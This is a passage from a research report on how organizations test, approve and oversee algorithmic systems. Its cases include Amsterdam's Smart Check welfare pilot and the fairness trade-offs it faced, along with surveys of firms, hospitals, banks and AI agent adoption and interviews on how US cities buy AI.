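The draft reports on an earlier round of 29 departments, which covered 37 of the largest American cities. Seven used some kind of data-driven algorithm, and those that had tried sophisticated versions had gone back to simpler ones. Departments without an algorithm mostly said they lacked the data or technical skill. However, every department had records of past inspections, which were all the simple algorithm in the pilot had needed.

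More than 70% of the 29 departments rated inspectors' discretion as important or very important. Managers said inspectors knew which businesses tended to fail and could plan sensible routes. One manager said restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, which software might miss. Two departments added that discretion helped prevent burnout, a benefit that counting violations would not measure.

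Inspectors did not always use the software they were given. One department had adopted an algorithm, but 39% of 36 inspectors there had never used its recommendations, and only four used them every week. This evidence comes from managers' accounts in a single kind of public body.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that was meant to eventually replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. In this screening, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check could start an investigation by flagging an application, but it could not reject the application.

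Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained Amsterdam's documents, several versions of its welfare fraud model and the model's test results. They published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a technical explanation of the tests.

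The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect.

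#### Who approved it

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. After the council's first meetings with the designers in late 2021, the city reduced the number of characteristics the algorithm used and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop the project. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

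Elected members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when officials were almost ready to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that the council was "being informed" and had no vote. By then the city had spent years building the model, and the people with most reason to object had already done so, with no effect on the city's decision to continue.

Better safeguards might not have won over the people affected. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society's summary of research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

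#### What counted as fair

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then investigated the cases the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also had to choose a measure of fairness, and its choice affected whether the model was judged fair. The figures in the table are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
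|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. Measure three shows the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam chose measure two because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on each group.

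No adjustment could have satisfied all four measures. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the proportion of flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, that is 53.0% × 33.3%, or 17.7%. If the city had still flagged 53.0% of them but reduced the share wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, only about 26% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong. The figure for Dutch applicants was 40%, so the gap between the two groups in the proportion of wrong flags would have widened.

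The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the model's training cases. It gave more weight to past applicants with Western nationalities who had merited investigation and to those with non-Western nationalities who had not, and less weight to the rest. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

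The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organizations rarely do before they deploy an algorithm. The caseworkers tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anyone deciding whether to approve Smart Check could therefore compare it with the process it would replace rather than with a perfect one.

#### What happened on live cases

After testing the model on old cases, the city moved in steps to live ones, and between June and August 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The pilot did not reproduce the earlier results. The model increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

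The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of its cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so a model trained on it would tend to flag too many ordinary cases. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the score at which the model flags an application, but finds the reversal in bias harder to explain.

The published accounts disagree about how much the city delegated during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, once the model began to affect real applicants, the city could no longer compare it with caseworkers on the same applications, which was the best comparison available.

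In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he and others wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told council members that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. His decision is consistent with both blame avoidance and ordinary democratic accountability, and the model's poor accuracy was reason enough to stop.

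The city went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". An approver can expect much more criticism for introducing a biased system than for keeping one already in place. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

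Amsterdam is a poor guide to how organizations usually behave. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, so neither would have discovered a reversal like Amsterdam's. Amsterdam was also unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city released its documents immediately, when it was confident that the system was fair.

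Published pilots therefore come disproportionately from organizations that are careful enough to test their systems and willing to share the results. Systems at other organizations may fail more often without anyone noticing. Even the evidence from Amsterdam has gaps. Privacy law prevented the reporters from seeing individual cases, so the city ran their tests. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

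### Consulting workers about the design

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise on Smart Check but could not block it. German employees have stronger rights over some workplace technology. Management must reach agreement with their elected works council on certain policies, including the use of technology to monitor performance. This gives workers some say over algorithmic management, which is software that does all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff.

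Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, tested what consultation might achieve in three German manufacturing firms. The experiment used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect both productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

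This suggests that consultation can reveal the terms on which people might agree to work under a system, and those terms could become part of its mandate. But the participants were judging a simulation, and nobody has shown that the agreed design would keep its productivity gains in daily use. Milanez calls for trials with more participants and in other industries and countries. The results may depend on German law, since managers have more reason to compromise with a works council whose agreement they need.

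When worker representatives get involved could matter as much as their legal rights. CEPS (2025), a European policy institute, argues that they need technical support and a role while a system is being developed, rather than a chance to react after the employer has bought it. Once a contract fixes what the software measures and how the vendor may change it, a works council may have little left to negotiate except how managers use the results.

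## Surveys of firms and public bodies

Researchers can survey thousands of organizations about which algorithmic systems they use, how they test them and who is accountable for the results, whereas experiments and pilots cover a handful of organizations at most. The accuracy of the answers depends on how much the respondents know and how candid they are.

### What managers told the OECD

Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Every firm had at least 20 employees. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports the full results. Its first author, Milanez, also ran the experiment in German factories.

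The questionnaire listed 15 uses of software. Four involve instructing workers, for example by allocating shifts. Seven involve monitoring them, from recording their hours to analysing the tone of their phone calls. The last four involve evaluating them, for example by setting targets or sanctioning poor performance. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software for any of the 15.

| Share of firms using at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
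|---|---|---|---|
| To instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| **Any of the 15 uses** | **90%** | **79%** | **40%** |

The four European countries ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. They differed from the United States mainly in how much software each firm used and how intrusive it was. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, while European firms typically had three to five. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, notes that 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

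The American answers are very uniform. This may be because firms buy one package with many functions, or because some managers said yes to most items on the list. The published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

Among managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of the survey, they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and nobody compared those decisions before and after they adopted the tools. The restaurant inspectors also preferred their own choices, though these turned up fewer violations than the algorithms' choices. Managers disagreed about whether the software makes decisions fairer. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were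 more likely to see no effect or an increase.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, held by 28%, was that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health.

These concerns exist even though nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as an impact assessment, an audit, an ethics officer or a complaints channel. Guidelines were the most common, and the share of firms that had them ranged from 46% to 91% across the six countries. A firm with only a page of guidelines would count toward the 90%. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives, but TUAC points out that these firms mainly consulted managers.

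Mid-level managers probably know which tools they use every day, but they may know much less about who approved them and on what evidence. The survey's headline figures do not cover the approvals or the evidence behind them.

### Why other surveys find so much less

*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares the OECD's figures with those of three other surveys from the same year. The estimates for Germany range from 16.5% to 78%.

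| Survey (2024) | Who answered | What counted | European Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | A computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets working hours | 42.3% of workers | 38.1% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | Digital tools used at their workplace for any of six management functions, including hiring and safety | 51.3% of workers | 47.5% |
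| Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | The person who knows most about health and safety, at workplaces with five or more staff | Machines, systems or computers that allocate work or monitor staff | 14.5% of firms | 16.5% |
| OECD employer survey | Mid-level managers, at firms with 20 or more staff | Software for any of 15 uses | 79% of firms (four countries) | 78% |

Some of the variation arises because two surveys count workers and two count firms. In a group of ten firms, nine might have 10 employees each and the tenth 210. If only the tenth uses the software, and uses it on all its employees, then 10% of firms have adopted it but 70% of workers are subject to it. The share of firms can also be higher than the share of workers, because a firm may use a tool on a single department.

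This cannot explain the difference between the two surveys of firms. The OECD survey excluded firms with fewer than 20 employees, which use this software less, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Only 28% of even the companies with more than 250 employees in the health and safety survey used algorithmic management.

The breadth of the question probably matters more, and both the OECD and De Micheli and colleagues give it as the main reason for the OECD's high figures. The OECD's definition covers software that partly automates a manager's task, and even software that collects data about workers without processing it. A firm with only an electronic time clock could therefore count as an adopter, and 44% of the European firms tracked working time with software. The surveys also had different types of respondents, and a safety officer, for example, may not know that the firm uses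 a program to rank its sales team.

Surveys of workers have their own problem, because many workers don't know what their employer uses. In a survey reported in UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, 34% of respondents could not say whether their workplace had algorithmic management tools. UNI Europa is a trade union federation, and most of the respondents worked in information technology and telecommunications, so they might be expected to know more than the average worker.

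The surveys also rank countries differently, so no simple correction would reconcile them. Denmark has the highest rate in the Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1%, but its rate in Eurobarometer, 47%, is below the European average.

Two analyses of the same survey can produce different rates. In October 2026 Eurofound, the European Union agency that runs the Working Conditions Survey, published a new analysis of the 2024 answers, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*. It reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the hours of 10%. These figures add up to 47%, so the earlier analysis's total of 42.3% would be possible only if hardly any employees were subject to more than one of the three. That is unlikely, since monitoring and task allocation are most common in the same sectors and occupations. The earlier analysis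 must have used a broader measure.

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution named after the study, cites the same survey for higher shares, 26.5% for monitoring and 27.4% for task allocation. Leaving out the self-employed does not explain the difference, because De Micheli and colleagues also find 42% for employees alone. A chart in Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers who say a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent. If the newer analysis used a stricter cut-off, that would explain the lower figures.

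The Parliament's resolution puts the share of companies using at least one form of algorithmic management at between one-quarter and 80%. That range is of limited help to a lawmaker who wants to know how many workplaces a new rule would affect. It is even less informative about delegation, because the headline rates combine companies where a manager sees a chart of sales figures with companies where a program assigns every shift without human approval.

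### What hospitals say about testing

The American Hospital Association asks American hospitals each year about predictive models built into their electronic patient records. These models estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or miss an appointment. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used such models, up from 66% a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The share was 44% among government-owned hospitals, the main public bodies in the survey, and 80% among non-profit hospitals.

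Hospitals that used the models also said whether they had tested them.

| What hospitals evaluated in 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals are missing from each row, so very few said outright that they did no testing, and far more said they did not know. The association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology to respond, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone checked the models for bias, either nobody did or the result never reached a senior official who would have needed it.

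The reported share of hospitals that test their models for bias depends on whether partial testing counts. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 round in the journal *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported their finding that 61% of hospitals using the models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues put the share testing for bias in the same year at 73%. Both analyses drew on 2,425 hospitals (the figure for Nong's study comes from the University of Minnesota). The two results probably differ because 44% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29% tested some or a few, and Nong and colleagues seem to have counted only the first group.

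The share of hospitals testing all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year, which is encouraging. However, only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, region and ownership, but weighting cannot correct for any hospitals that did not respond because they had no testing to report. A "yes" also does not show what the hospital tested for, whether it tested before or after starting to use the model, or what it would have done with a bad result. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its test results, but a hospital that filed its results and changed nothing would still count as testing in this survey.

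Responsibility for the testing is widely shared. Two-thirds of the hospitals named a special committee or task force for predictive AI as responsible, 60% named heads of department and 55% a designated senior executive. Three-quarters named more than one of the options, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more errors than one, but when four share responsibility, each can assume that another has done the testing.

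The survey also suggests that hospitals often get predictive models through their records supplier. Among hospitals whose patient records ran on the market leader's software, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of the rest. Four out of five hospitals that used models had models from the company that supplied their records. Many hospitals may therefore use predictive models largely because of a records system they chose years earlier without prediction in mind.

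### British banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British financial firms, regularly survey them about AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used it. The share was 86% in the fourth and latest survey, published in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

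The new survey asked about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks and act on other software. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 based on *Financial Times* coverage, states that 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% would be roughly two firms.

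Comparing these figures with those from the 2024 survey does not show whether firms have become more cautious, because the 2024 percentages are shares of AI uses and the new ones are shares of firms. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55% of AI uses in the 2024 survey involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. A bank with fifty uses of AI, one of them highly autonomous, would barely affect the 2024 percentages but would count fully in the new ones.

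The answers about evidence are less reassuring than those about autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Firms that largely trust the seller instead of validating a system themselves resemble Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who approves what she has no time to investigate.

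The 2024 survey found that 84% of firms had a person accountable for their approach to AI, according to a guide by the vendor GLACIS (2026). British rules on senior managers' accountability give firms a strong reason to name someone. But the figure does not show whether anyone is accountable for each separate system, and the person accountable for a bank's whole approach to AI may never have heard of the model that declines a particular loan.

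### AI agents in 2026

Most of the other evidence on agents comes from trade surveys, whose results seem at first to contradict each other. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers said their teams' AI could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% of organizations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Yet *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its survey limited agents to looking things up.

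| Survey | Who answered | Who has a commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, in seven sectors worldwide | Vanson Bourne, a research firm, ran it. The chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, comments on the results, which suggests that Avanade paid for it |
| Zorz | 1,100 decision-makers in IT and security | An executive of Illumio, which sells security software, comments on the results |
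| PYMNTS | 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | PYMNTS, a business news and research company, published its own survey |

A consultancy gains if companies feel that their controls are inadequate, and a security vendor gains if companies worry about what their agents can reach. These interests may have influenced the choice of survey questions and of results to publicize, but they don't make the answers false.

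The results also conflict less than they appear to, because the surveys cover different uses of AI. Pogorelec's figures cover five kinds of AI, from chatbots (59%) to text and code generators (54%), and include robotic process automation, which follows fixed rules and has run without review in many offices for years. PYMNTS asked technology executives about agents' access to company systems. A wholesaler could let a chatbot answer customers without review but forbid agents to place orders, so its truthful answers to the two surveys could seem to conflict.

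The sample in the PYMNTS survey is tiny. Its percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 firms in each sector, in which case the 5% of retailers that let agents carry out actions with human approval were a single company. If 20 randomly chosen wholesalers all gave the same answer, as many as one in six wholesalers overall could still do something different. Some answers may also describe a policy for agents that the firm does not yet have, because the article says in one place that firms limit agents to look-up access and in another that they *would*.

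#### Did companies lose trust in a month?

The technology news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let AI agents make changes to live ("production") software that have passed automated tests but that no person has reviewed. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among companies with agents, the share allowing this, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

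The July and August samples had different respondents, all of them VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. Plumb reports this group's results separately, which allows a rough estimate of everyone else's answers. The estimate assumes that final decision-makers made up the same share of the companies with agents as of the whole sample.

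| Allow unreviewed changes or plan to | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | about 65% | about 50% |
| **All companies with agents** | **75%** | **56%** |

Both groups became more cautious. The larger share of decision-makers in August cannot explain the fall, because they were the more permissive group in both months and their increase should have raised the total by about two points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had agents, and even if the July sample was no larger, two random samples of that size would rarely differ by 19 points.

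But the samples were not random, and another result suggests that they differed in ways the job titles do not show. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. It is unlikely that more than a quarter of these companies adopted one supplier's product within a few weeks. More likely, August's respondents worked at different kinds of companies, which may always have been more careful with agents. Spending plans also hardly changed. The share naming human review as the area where their reliability budget would grow most was 31% in July and 30% in August, which is odd if many companies had just decided to keep their reviewers.

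The level in August may be more useful than the decline. Of the companies with agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk agents or changes to go live without review, and another 24% planned to. Zorz reports that, in a different sample, roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation unchecked. Logs of what coding agents do would be better evidence than either figure.

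Plumb also reports that 61% of companies that test agents and other AI features before launch had at least one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. A company with hundreds of features could easily have one such failure, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the tests are wrong. Still, an approver has reason to ask what happened to the last few systems that passed.

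### Policies on paper

Survey respondents can usually say reliably whether a policy, a committee or a named person exists. It is harder for them to know whether these affect decisions, and their answers tend to become less favourable as the questions become more precise. In Zorz's survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

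Managers and workers also give different answers. The Parliament's resolution cites Eurobarometer results in which more than half of employers and managers said they had told staff about the digital technologies in use, while less than half of people in work said their employer had told them. Only 18% of people in work recalled a detailed explanation. The two groups did not necessarily come from the same firms, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between workplaces. Some may also arise because an employer who sends one email can sincerely report having informed everyone.

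Some managers suspect that their rules aren't always followed. In Pogorelec's survey, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it, and 32% believed AI was being used in ways their compliance team would not approve of. The survey also found that 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite knowing the security risk. If the company has a policy against this, it could truthfully report that policy in a survey even though the manager broke it.

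A questionnaire about human oversight at NaviHealth would have recorded that a physician made the final decision, but it would have missed the case managers' targets unless it included a question about them.

The surveys offer little evidence on whether firms' governance measures work. More than a year after the OECD's survey appeared, its conference session programme, *Governing algorithmic management tools* (2026), still listed the effectiveness of these measures as a question to examine. Survey designers could get closer to an answer by asking how many systems an organization's approvers had refused, restricted or withdrawn in the past year, and why. A committee that has never refused a system may have seen only good proposals, or it may not have examined them closely, and its minutes could help establish which.

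## Interviews with the officials who buy algorithmic systems

Officials will sometimes describe how their organization bought an algorithmic system, even when the paperwork is confidential. Public bodies are good to ask because many buy such systems rather than build them, and they are spending more on them. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025), British government contracts for AI projects reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024.

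The most detailed account comes from Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and asked them to walk through a typical purchase. They defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where they could, they also read the cities' procurement handbooks, policies and contract templates. All seven cities had already bought AI, for uses ranging from routing school buses to detecting gunshots, and five could not build their own.

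The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and introductions, which may have favoured people already interested in the subject. Ten of the 19 worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000, so the findings may not apply to small towns. Sixteen worked in IT or innovation departments, and none was listed as working for the police or social services. Most interviewees therefore reviewed or supported purchases, and their complaints about impatient colleagues give only one side of the argument.

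### The steps of a full purchase

When vendors compete for a contract, the purchase usually takes six steps. The table's last column is an inference from the interviewees' accounts, and the powers it describes vary by city.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An employee identifies a use for an AI system | The employee's own department, or IT staff in cities where their review is compulsory |
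| Solicitation | The city publishes its requirements and invites proposals | Procurement staff, if the request breaks purchasing rules |
| Review and award | City employees score the proposals and watch demonstrations | The evaluators, by rejecting every proposal |
| Contract negotiation | The city and the vendor agree on price, support and liability | Either side, by walking away |
| Legislation (some cities only) | The city council votes on the contract | Elected council members |
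| Deployment | Staff start using the system | Managers can switch it off, but the city may still have to pay |

One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues the records of a past technology purchase. Ten employees had scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the project team. They then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. A vendor could score well on both criteria even if its system made many mistakes.

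The IT department's power varies widely. In one city, every employee has to request an IT review before buying software. In another, departments such as the police have traditionally operated independently and do not have to consult IT.

Even a compulsory review may not give reviewers the right to refuse a purchase. A privacy specialist who reviews AI purchases said that her team could not "mandate people walk away from things, despite risks" (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, an earlier version of the study). Her department advises, but someone else approves the purchases. An IT director in a different city had more authority because its council had made the AI review a condition of purchase. She turned down a system when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In cities where reviewers lacked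 this authority, many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the city's standards.

Procurement offices may be badly placed to refuse for another reason. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that a procurement office acts as an agent for other departments, buying what they want. Asking it to police a welfare department's choice of software reverses that relationship, which is especially awkward if both belong to the same organization.

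### How purchases skip steps

Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount without seeking competing proposals, often with a government credit card called a purchasing card. Johnson and colleagues withheld the exact limits, but one IT director said his city's limit was in the tens of thousands of dollars. He had little way of knowing what departments bought below that limit, except by searching the financial records afterwards. A chief data officer elsewhere said, "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards."

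Free tools leave even less of a record. In some cities, an employee can start using a free chatbot or transcription service without telling anyone. Companies, foundations and universities also donate systems. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its predictive policing technology to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". One of the seven cities sends donations through its procurement office anyway, because a gift still comes with a contract and a description of the work.

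A city can also reuse a contract that another government has negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. The city avoids running its own competition and usually accepts the existing terms. One chief information officer said his city had strong incentives to use state contracts because the state gets low prices and has already dealt with legal compliance.

A state that adopts terms negotiated by another state gets the omissions along with the good prices. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) examined more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. More than four in five had come through a single cooperative program of this kind.

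Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard legal language made up 77% of them, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability, for example by requiring tests for bias. That is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts must have had none. These counts don't measure how well a contract protects a city, since one strong clause can do more than ten weak ones. Kim and Kesari count indemnification, the promise to cover the other side's losses, as standard language, but a procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that he negotiates such clauses to settle whether the vendor will pay if someone sues the city for bias.

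#### AI that nobody set out to buy

Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* reports that vendors increasingly add AI features under existing contracts, without a new purchase and without notifying city staff or the public. Officials told Johnson and colleagues that they often learned of a new feature only when a user pointed it out. If the feature begins to recommend decisions, the system exceeds its mandate without any action by the city.

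Cities can also buy AI without knowing it, as part of a service. One city hired a firm to assess its streets to help decide where construction money should go. It later discovered that the firm had graded the streets with its own AI model. City staff had not looked for AI because the contract was for professional services and did not mention software.

One interviewee said that, to their knowledge, their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had. That person would have answered a survey sincerely but incorrectly.

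#### How common the shortcuts are

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by these other routes. They did not count purchases, so "most" is based on their interviewees' impressions. One interviewee said that the vast majority of the software purchases they handled fell below the limit for a full competition. European evidence is similar. Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed 16 buyers, providers and procurement experts about the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, a summary of their 2026 paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, AI often enters through software updates, connected products such as vehicles and traffic lights, and pilots. Some public bodies keep a pilot's price below the limit for a full competition and then let it run indefinitely.

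Officials who take shortcuts may be acting in good faith. A director of procurement recalled a colleague who had already decided which vendor was best and did not want a competition that would "take months". Holding one for every $20 subscription would waste far more than it saved. But in many cities, people outside the department look at the software only during the competition.

### Why price is a poor guide to risk

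The same director explained that spending limits exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. This makes sense for school buses, because the main dangers are that the city will overpay or that an official will favour a friend, and both matter more as the price rises.

The harm from software that sorts people depends on how many people it affects and what they stand to lose, rather than on its price. Suppose a city requires competing proposals for any purchase above $25,000. It would need them to buy a $40,000 mower, but not to subscribe to a $200-a-month program that ranks 20,000 applicants for public housing. If the program wrongly put 1% of the applicants at the bottom of the list, 200 households would lose their chance of a home.

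Those numbers are invented, but real prices vary just as widely. In slides presenting their study, Johnson and colleagues list two systems that became controversial. Detroit's facial recognition software, which led to wrongful arrests, cost $1,045,843. The predictive policing tool that raised concerns about racial bias in Los Angeles cost $50,000, about a twentieth as much.

Free tools can also put a city's data at risk. One IT director found that an employee had been using a free transcription service that collected data without proper consent. The vendor could have used residents' information or confidential government business to improve its models.

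Low prices also remove an accidental safeguard. Four interviewees recalled systems that their cities had rejected as too expensive. A city that turned down a $100,000 system for that reason might accept a similar one for $5,000 without ever deciding whether it was a good idea.

### What buyers ask about

Besides price, the cities' IT reviewers usually asked whether software was secure, easy to use, easy to set up and compatible with the city's existing systems. These questions come from buying ordinary software, which buyers generally assume does what its programmers intended. A payroll program that adds correctly in one city will do so in another, but a model trained on one city's records may perform worse where the residents or records differ. Reviewers do not usually ask about this in a traditional software purchase, nor do they usually ask for evidence that the system measures what it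 is supposed to measure.

When one city recently bought a chatbot, its team did not consider that it might give residents false information. The interviewee said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Cities with established privacy programs tended to ask more questions, such as where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use.

Officials who ask how well a model performs also need to be able to interpret the answer. A privacy manager described requesting a model's R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model accounts for, and then not knowing whether the answer was good. R-squared is hard to judge on its own because it depends on how much the outcomes vary as well as on the size of the model's errors. Suppose software predicts how long building permits will take, with a typical error of three days. In a city where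 waiting times have a standard deviation of ten days, its R-squared is 1 − 9/100, or 0.91. In a city where the standard deviation is four days, the same typical error gives an R-squared of 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. A vendor could therefore mislead the second city by accurately quoting the first city's figure. An official also could not tell from either figure whether a three-day error matters in practice.

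Vendors can also choose which measure to report. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* quotes a report by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, in which some vendors complained that competitors win contracts by presenting their most favourable number. In Amsterdam, where about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, software that never flagged anybody would have been about 97% accurate while catching no fraud. To discover this, a buyer would have to ask what share of fraudulent applications the software caught.

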